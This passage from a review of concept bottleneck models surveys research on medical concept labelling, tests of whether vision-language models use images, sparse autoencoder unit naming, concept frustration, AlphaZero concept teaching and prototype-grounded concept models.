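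Three-dimensional scans are harder to label, because there are few models for them and a single scan contains many organs. *MedConcept* (Haque, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) starts from Merlin, a vision-language model for abdominal CT scans. It trains a sparse autoencoder on Merlin's features and names each unit after the closest term in a medical vocabulary, much as *Discover-then-Name* does with everyday words. The vocabulary comes from the Unified Medical Language System, with synonyms added by ChatGPT.

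To check the names, another model, MedGemma, compares each scan's most active concepts with the radiologist's report and classifies each concept as supported, contradicted or left open. On one dataset of 25,494 scans, it classified a median of 30–35% of the top 25 concepts as supported. On a second dataset of 9,262 scans, it classified fewer than 10% as supported and more than 80% as unsupported.

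These figures are low, but they don't measure the error rate, because radiologists often leave normal and secondary findings out of their reports and a correct concept can then count as unsupported. Haque and colleagues think that differences in reporting style explain much of the gap between the two datasets. Without a clinician's review of the scans themselves, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from reporting style and how much from wrong concept names. They also don't use the concepts to make a diagnosis, so their results don't show how diagnostic accuracy would compare with that of an opaque network.

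### Do medical models look at the image?

A vision-language model can label common cases correctly by relying on what is usually true. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 100 medical images of unusual anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. The questions were simple, such as how many kidneys are visible or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. The 25 models tested averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. Three medical students scored 91% and 83%, respectively.

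The models' errors mostly matched what typical anatomy would suggest. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. In one model family, accuracy on unusual anatomy rose only from 25.0% for the smallest model to 25.9% for the largest, which has over a hundred times as many parameters. Warning the models about rare anatomy usually raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points, and more reasoning changed it by at most 4.

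Medical training seems to have increased the model's reliance on what anatomy usually looks like more than it improved its ability to read images. MedGemma 4B, a medical model with the same architecture as the general model Gemma 3 4B, scored much higher than Gemma on typical anatomy (69.9% against 43.9%) but slightly lower on unusual anatomy (33.0% against 37.0%).

This is a serious problem for concept labels because it would not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, the most common kind of fused kidney. A labeller that answered "two separate kidneys" for everyone would be right 99.8% of the time but miss every patient with a horseshoe kidney.

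The test included models from as late as 2025, but not GPT-4.1, which labels images for the Mechanistic CBM. Mayer and colleagues deliberately chose rare cases, so the 28% isn't an estimate of accuracy in a clinic. But the matched pairs of images and the students' results make it hard to attribute the models' low accuracy to the questions.

A second kind of test uses counterfactual images. If a model uses the image, replacing or removing that image should lower its accuracy. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026) ran this test on small open models, using 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. The table gives the share of correct answers.

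| Model | Real image | Scrambled image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Same model, further trained on medical images | 58.8% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| Same model, trained to respond to image changes | 63.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

Further training on medical images made the model only 2.3 points better when given the image but 20.3 points better without it. The model had mostly learned which answers tend to follow which questions.

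In another experiment, the researchers replaced each image with a similar one that had a different recorded answer. This lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. That contrast overstates the difference, because a model that starts at around 57% on questions it can partly answer without the image could hardly lose 48 points. The replacement image may also have belonged to a different question, in which case the original answer could still be right.

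The last row of the table shows an attempted repair, in which Zafar and colleagues rewarded the model for changing its answer when a similar image with a different correct answer replaced the original. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points over the base model, but the repaired model kept the same answer for 70% of scrambled images, up from 52%. Some of the training data came from the same benchmarks as the test, which may also have raised accuracy.

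Both studies used models that answer questions in words, so they give direct evidence about labellers of that type but only indirect evidence about models like CXR-CLIP and MONET, which compare an image with a phrase. For both types, it is sensible to test a labeller on cases where the concept and the usual answer disagree.

### Adding the clinical guideline

Doctors don't just list signs. They combine them according to guidelines, and for breast imaging the standard is BI-RADS, which defines terms such as "spiculated margin" and links them to categories of cancer risk. Harmanani and colleagues built this knowledge into a system called MedCBR, which has three stages:

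1. For each training image, a vision-language model receives the signs a radiologist marked, the true diagnosis and a summary of the guideline, and writes a short report.
2. A CLIP model learns to match each image with its report while also learning to predict the signs and the diagnosis.
3. For a new image, a reasoning model receives the predicted signs, the predicted probability of cancer and the guideline, and writes an explanation.

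The main ultrasound set contains 1,875 images from 1,064 patients, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy and 15 signs marked by a radiologist. MedCBR reached an AUROC of 94.2% on ultrasound and 84.0% on mammograms, slightly above the general CLIP model without concepts. The label-free CBM reached only 60.0% and 70.0%.

However, MedCBR predicts both the signs and the diagnosis directly from the image features, so it isn't a bottleneck model. Correcting a sign changes the written explanation but not the predicted probability of cancer. An explanation could be convincing but unrelated to the reason for the prediction.

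A general vision-language model can apply a diagnostic guideline correctly and still fail to see signs of cancer. A radiologist reviewed 20 cases and gave MedGemma full marks for applying the guideline to the signs it named, yet it detected only 35% of cancers on ultrasound and 45% on mammograms. MedCBR detected 82.5% of cancers on ultrasound, compared with 93.9% for radiologists, but it raised far fewer false alarms.

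### Where a bottleneck costs little

Harmanani and colleagues also trained true bottleneck versions, in which the diagnosis depends only on the predicted signs. These versions and the team's test on the CUB bird photographs give an unusually direct comparison between a medical task and a general one. The first two columns are AUROC and the third is accuracy.

| Model | Ultrasound | Mammograms | Birds |
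|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without concepts | 93.5% | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Bottleneck | 91.8% | 81.8% | 67.0% |
| Bottleneck trained with guideline reports | 92.0% | 83.1% | 72.9% |
| MedCBR, no bottleneck | 94.2% | 84.0% | 86.1% |

With guideline reports, the concept bottleneck model (CBM) is 1.5 points behind the opaque model on ultrasound and 0.7 points ahead on mammograms, a lead smaller than the variation between runs. On birds it is 12.8 points behind. The breast imaging tasks have only two outcomes, and radiologists developed the BI-RADS terms to tell them apart, while the bird attributes have to separate 200 species. CBMs may be better suited to professions that have already agreed on a vocabulary for their decisions than to general image collections.

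All three concept models in the table learned the signs from human labels, so their results don't show that a label-free model could do as well. AdaCBM, a label-free method that adds a trainable adapter between CLIP and the concepts, comes closer, with 87.9% on ultrasound and 75.6% on mammograms. So most of the label-free CBM's deficit on ultrasound seems to come from using CLIP without adapting it.

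In the best case, on simulated data with a complete concept vocabulary, a CBM can nearly match an opaque network. De Felice and colleagues generated data from five networks of variables covering lung disease, cell proteins, car insurance, patient monitoring and hail forecasts. An ordinary linear CBM with concept labels for all the relevant variables was within 0.4 points of the opaque network on all five datasets. This is expected, because the concepts are the variables that generated the outcome.

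In specialised fields, the clearest example of a label-free method nearly matching an opaque network comes from text. Stammer and colleagues applied AnyBottle to PubMed-20k, where the task is to identify the role of each sentence in a medical abstract, such as describing a method or reporting a result. With 100 concepts, AnyBottle reached 76.03% balanced accuracy, 0.02 points below its opaque teacher. A linear classifier on all 25,893 active units reached only 73.58%.

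The concepts for medical abstracts also seem at least as easy to describe as those for news articles. One language model described each concept, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions had a correlation with the real activations of 0.53 for medical abstracts and 0.47 for news. But recognising that a sentence describes a method takes little medical knowledge, and the backbone, Gemma-2-2B, was probably trained on many scientific abstracts. The result is therefore better evidence that a backbone trained on the language of the field has an advantage than that the concepts would be useful for diagnosis.

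### When the conditions change

Hospitals differ in their scanners and patients, so a medical classifier may receive images unlike its training data. An opaque network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. This should be harder for a CBM whose concept list contains only clinical signs.

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues tested their method, KnoBo, in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024). KnoBo has a language model retrieve passages from medical textbooks or PubMed, a database of medical research, and write concepts based on them, so the concepts don't depend only on what the model learned in training. The tests covered 20 datasets of chest X-rays and skin lesions. In some of them, a property such as the patient's sex or the hospital correlated with the diagnosis in the training images but was no longer a reliable guide to it in the test images. On these confounded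 datasets, KnoBo outperformed fine-tuned opaque networks by 32.4% on average, and PubMed was the best source of concepts.

That is a large advantage in a setting where opaque networks are known to be fragile. KnoBo's lead could be much smaller when test and training images come from the same source. Leakage could also weaken the protection, since a score named after a clinical sign can still carry information about the hospital.

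A small experiment by De Felice and colleagues shows that using concepts doesn't by itself stop a model from learning a misleading pattern. They trained models to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, colouring every odd digit green in training and every even digit green in the test. All the models failed, including C²BM, because the networks that produce the concept scores had learned the colour rule. But C²BM had removed the link between colour and parity from its graph, and once someone supplied the correct digit, its accuracy rose to about 90%, a larger improvement than for any other model.

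### Working without a domain model

Many fields have no equivalent of CXR-CLIP or MONET. A developer can still improve the concept list with little effort by taking it from a professional standard like BI-RADS or from documents in the field, but they also need a model that can recognise those concepts.

One way to get that recognition is to train an ordinary network on the task and extract concepts from it, as the Mechanistic CBM does. Its skin-lesion model has 73 concepts, few enough for a specialist to check or rename every one. AnyBottle's skin-lesion results suggest that adapting the concept pool to the field is essential. Both approaches need enough labelled cases to train a reasonable classifier, so neither can be used for some rare diseases.

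Where cases are scarce but experts are available, a small number of human concept labels may be a better choice. Debole and colleagues' VH-CBM, for example, needed only 340 labelled images and no text encoder. Labelling 340 images would take 5,100 yes-or-no judgements for the 15 BI-RADS signs and 24,820 for the 73 skin-lesion concepts. A developer would have to test whether so few images are enough for scans. The labelled images would also give the developer a way to measure whether the concept scores are right, which most label-free medical models lack.

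## What happens when a useful feature has no name?

Breast imaging suits concept models partly because radiologists already agree on words for what they look for. A trained network can also use features that have no agreed name. The table shows four kinds of feature and the step at which a method that starts from words tends to fail on each.

| Kind of feature | Example | Where the method fails |
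|---|---|---|
| Has a common name | "green object" | Scoring: CLIP also gives the phrase a high score for green walls |
| Has a name only experts use | "blue-white veil" on a skin lesion | Scoring: general models have rarely seen the phrase next to a matching picture. Sometimes the language model also leaves it off the list |
| Takes many words to describe | Feet with two toes pointing forward and two backward | Filtering: the phrase is too long. If it passes, CLIP may still miss the arrangement |
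| People have no concept for it | A pattern behind a chess program's moves | Listing: nobody can write the phrase |

Which row a feature belongs in can depend on the reader. Ornithologists call that arrangement of toes "zygodactyl", so an expert could have put back the concept that the length filter removed.

For the first three kinds, labelled example images can replace or supplement the phrase, as in Debole and colleagues' VH-CBM. If people have no concept for a feature, nobody can label the examples either, so someone has to find the feature in the network first.

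### Do nameless features carry the missing accuracy?

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines use different concepts. If a classifier's accuracy depended heavily on concepts that have no human word, a model restricted to words could never be as accurate, however good its list of words.

The Mechanistic CBM partly tests whether the accuracy gap comes from features that have no name, because its concepts come from the opaque network but all have names in ordinary English. With about five concepts per decision, it recovers 10.0 of the 14.0 points by which the label-free CBM trails the opaque network on ImageNet, and 15.6 of the 18.6 points on birds. Most of the gap therefore came from poor concept lists and poor labels, not from features that English can't name. Some of the improvement may be due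 to GPT-4.1 labelling images better than CLIP does, which is also unrelated to whether a feature has a name.

This test could miss some nameless features. A score named "black mask across eyes" can carry other information about the class, so a nameless feature may enter the model under the wrong name. The remaining three or four points could come from nameless features, labelling errors, or features that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) never extracted.

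### When a missing concept distorts the others

Leaving out a concept can also change how the remaining ones relate to each other. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other, but a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. The two concepts seem to contradict each other until the traveller adds a third, depth.

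To find such cases, they compare a CBM's concept directions with the directions an SAE finds in the same features. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to one SAE direction. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

Suppose Z is −0.6, so the two known concepts oppose each other. An SAE direction consistent with this would align with one concept and oppose the other, making S₁ × S₂ negative. If S₁ is −0.5 and S₂ is −0.4, the direction opposes both concepts and the product is +0.20. The frustration is then 0.20, and the pair's score is the largest frustration over all SAE directions.

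Ordinary cosine similarity didn't work here, because it counts differences that have nothing to do with the task. Parisini and colleagues use

similarity(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu × vᵀFv)

F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ

where p is the probability an opaque model gives to one of two classes, and g is the direction in which a change to the features would alter its answer fastest. The average covers inputs that the opaque model finds hard to decide.

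This choice means the measure needs a non-linear opaque model. In a linear probe for two classes, g is the same for every input, so every similarity is +1 or −1 and the signs can never conflict. Parisini and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer.

They also derive how much accuracy a missing concept costs in a simplified setting, with two classes, normally distributed concepts and linear relationships. The best classifier that uses only the known concepts has

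accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √((T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²))

T₁ is the useful signal in the known concepts. T₃ is the part of the missing concept's signal that is inferable from the known concepts, and T₄ is the rest. T₂ is positive if the inferable part reinforces the known signal and negative if it opposes it. σ² is noise in the class labels. In this invented example, T₁ and T₄ + σ² are both 1.

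| Missing concept's effect on the known signal | T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces it | 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25 | 81% |
| Unrelated to it | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 75% |
| Works against it | 1 − 1 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 65% |

The part one can't infer is the same in all three rows, yet accuracy differs by 16 points. Frustration lowers accuracy mainly through T₂. In 600 simulated datasets, CBMs were significantly less accurate when the missing concept was frustrating than when it was reinforcing, while the opaque models were equally accurate in both conditions. The scores for the known concepts were also less accurate. Label-free concept scores may lose less accuracy, because these CBMs trained their concept and class layers jointly and most label-free methods don't.

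The evidence from real data is weaker and comes from two tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and sentiment intensity as the missing one. The other was to tell gulls from terns, with "solid wing pattern" missing. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two, with a p-value of 0.0488 over ten rounds of cross-validation. That is barely significant, and the rounds share most of their training data. Parisini and colleagues also chose concepts that they already knew to be frustrating, and all of them had names. The results support using frustration as a sign that a concept list is incomplete, but they don't show that it can help someone find a concept nobody has thought of.

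### Why a name is only a hypothesis

The methods that name concepts after extracting them differ in how thoroughly they test the names. *Discover-then-Name* picks the nearest word and doesn't test it. According to *AnyBottle*, such matching tends to miss exactly where a concept stops applying. For the Mechanistic CBM, GPT-4.1 receives contrasting images, which rule out some names that are too broad. *AnyBottle*'s image-editing agent provides the most thorough test of the three, but it tries only a limited number of edits, and Stammer and colleagues list checking its names as an open problem. Even if a name is correct, the unit may not be a sound basis for a decision.

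Stammer and colleagues tested names for text units by checking how well each name predicted when its unit would be active. For the units they had selected, the correlations were 0.47 on news and 0.53 on medical abstracts. For the full pool of SAE units, the averages were only 0.33 and 0.45, so their selection procedure favours units that are easier to describe. That advantage disappeared on news when the teacher was a small language model without task training. The 30 selected units then averaged 0.09, so their names predicted almost nothing about when they were active, but the classifier still matched its teacher's accuracy.

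Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this test to images:

1. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a vision-language model captions every square.
2. A language model reads the captions for five images that strongly activate a unit, together with the activation in each square, and proposes a concept.
3. Given only that concept and new captions, the language model predicts the activation in every square of ten more images. Five of these activate the unit strongly and five are random.
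4. The unit's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Across 27 combinations of SAE type, backbone and dataset, the SAEs reproduced the backbone's features well, explaining between 89% and 99% of the variance. Yet the average score for the names ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one of these set-ups lowered the score to about zero, so the test does measure something.

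A unit with a low score may still be meaningful. The captioner processes one sixteenth of the picture at a time and describes only colours, shapes and textures, so it can miss what the unit detects. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the captioner or the language model also lower the score. Because the test depends on words throughout, a unit that reliably detects something people have no word for would score as badly as one that responds at random.

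Many of these SAEs were also less sparse than those in concept models. In the standard type, about half the units were active at once, compared with about 39 of 8,192 in the Mechanistic CBM for ImageNet. The sparsest type, with under 1% active, had average scores of 0.28 to 0.43, and these scores are probably a better guide to the SAEs that concept models use.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the automatic scores with people's predictions for two units, which the language model had named "branches" and "water". The 16 participants' scores averaged 0.51 and 0.63, below the language model's 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 images, the correlation between the human and automatic scores was 0.62, but with so few images the true value could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

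### Measuring coherence without words

Researchers can test whether a unit detects one consistent thing, without naming it, by checking whether the images that activate it are alike. An existing measure, the Monosemanticity Score, compares those images using cosine similarity in a separate image encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) show in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that the score depends heavily on the encoder. Pairs of images have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, so units look more coherent when the score uses CLIP.

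Their alternative compares which SAE units each image activates. For two images with sets of active units A and B, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one image activates units 3, 7 and 9 and another activates units 3, 7 and 12, they share two of the four units, so their overlap is 0.5. A unit's score is the average overlap between pairs of images that activate it. In one example, a unit that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food scored 0.05, while one that responded to islands and musical instruments scored 0.12. The older measure ranked them in the opposite order.

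The new score has its own bias, because it favours units whose images share a context. A unit for "bird wings" will score well, since wings usually appear with beaks and feathers, but a perfect detector of the colour red could score badly, because fire engines, berries and robins have little else in common. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the older measure doesn't correlate with their naming test either. None of these scores alone can separate interpretable units from uninterpretable ones.

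### Teaching chess concepts without naming them

The fourth kind of feature is useful in an interpretable model only if people can understand concepts that don't already have names. Chess provides a way to test whether they can. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that its network still represents many familiar ideas. But AlphaZero plays better than any person and may also use ideas that people lack.

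In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unnamed concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They started with positions where AlphaZero's search ranked one line of play above another. They defined a concept as a vector with few non-zero entries whose dot product with the network's activations is higher along the better-ranked line than along the other.

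Two filters then removed most candidates. To check that a concept was teachable, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept's vector better than activations from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the rest.

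Each grandmaster first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions before solving new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

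The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to a natural square. One player called an idea from this concept useful but "not natural".

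This is encouraging evidence that experts can learn from an unnamed concept, but it comes from only four people. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small, because the mix of improvements and declines implies at least 0.3. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. The earlier version of AlphaZero improved less when the researchers trained it on random positions, so they could rule out general learning in its case, but the human study had no such comparison.

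The study also tested whether grandmasters could find a good move, whereas the user of a CBM has to judge whether a concept is present. Schut and colleagues concede that it may be unclear what the example positions for one concept have in common. A player could benefit from the examples without being able to check a concept score.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues avoided the need for new language by teaching with puzzles, but they say a truly new concept may require a new term. Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining such terms. They concede that a long description in existing words might capture any concept, but argue that people couldn't discuss much if they had to describe a house every time they meant one. They add that a short word can be combined with others, as in "houseboat".

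They add that inventing a word for a feature helps people avoid assuming too much about it. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". An invented name would have reminded readers that the unit may not track exactly what they mean by sentiment. The same applies to a unit labeled "antlers" in a concept model if it responds to every deer.

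To show how this could work, they added a new word to the language model Gemma and trained only the vector that represents it. One such word, standing for diverse answers, helped Gemma make much more varied guesses in a game where it had to find a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 tries.

That experiment taught the model a human concept. Only one of their three experiments used a word for a concept of the model's own, namely what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. When they asked for extremely good answers in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. They found the style of one resulting recipe effusive and noted that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings. Ordinary English describes both tendencies well enough,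 so the experiment doesn't show that the concept needed a new word.

A coined word could shorten a concept model's explanations by replacing a long description they would otherwise repeat. But new users wouldn't understand the word until someone explained it or showed them examples.

### Defining a concept by pictures

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, build the examples into the model. Their model, PGCM, learns a fixed number of small pictures called prototypes. Each one has a row in a table that lists the concepts it shows, such as "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair". To classify an image, PGCM

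1. cuts the image into parts with a segmentation model,
2. finds the most similar prototype for each part,
3. gives the part that prototype's concepts, as yes-or-no values, and
4. predicts the class from these concepts.

A concept's meaning is therefore explicit. If only two prototypes have "red" in their rows, then

red is present ⇔ the part looks like prototype 1 or prototype 2

UCBM, Schrodi and colleagues' method, also shows users example crops, but these only illustrate the vector that produces the score. In PGCM, the score depends on the prototypes themselves. Halfway through training, PGCM replaces each prototype with the closest real image part, which keeps the pictures realistic. It also computes each prototype's features from its picture, so a prototype can't contain information that the picture lacks.

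| Dataset | Opaque network | CBM | PGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 64.5% | 63.6% | 63.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | 84.7% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| ColorMNIST+ (sums of two digits) | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Defining concepts by pictures loses little accuracy compared with an opaque network, but the opaque network for birds is weak, scoring about 12 points below the ResNet-18 in other studies. Colamonaco and colleagues also skipped segmentation on the bird dataset, so each prototype is a whole photograph. The model could therefore recognise the species and assign the concepts that species usually has, even those that aren't visible.

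The table of prototypes, which an ordinary CBM lacks, also lets people repair mistakes. When the researchers trained the model on digits with deliberately wrong concept labels, some prototypes ended up with the wrong digit in their row. Correcting those rows raised accuracy on clean test images from 92.8% to 97.8%.

All the concepts in these experiments had names and labels. Colamonaco and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could supply the labels instead, which would bring back that model's errors. The same design could also define a concept that has no name, since a row could list "concept 14" instead of "blond hair". The user would still have to work out what the concept's pictures have in common, because a neural network determines which parts count as alike without providing an explanation. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives the user more pictures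 to compare.
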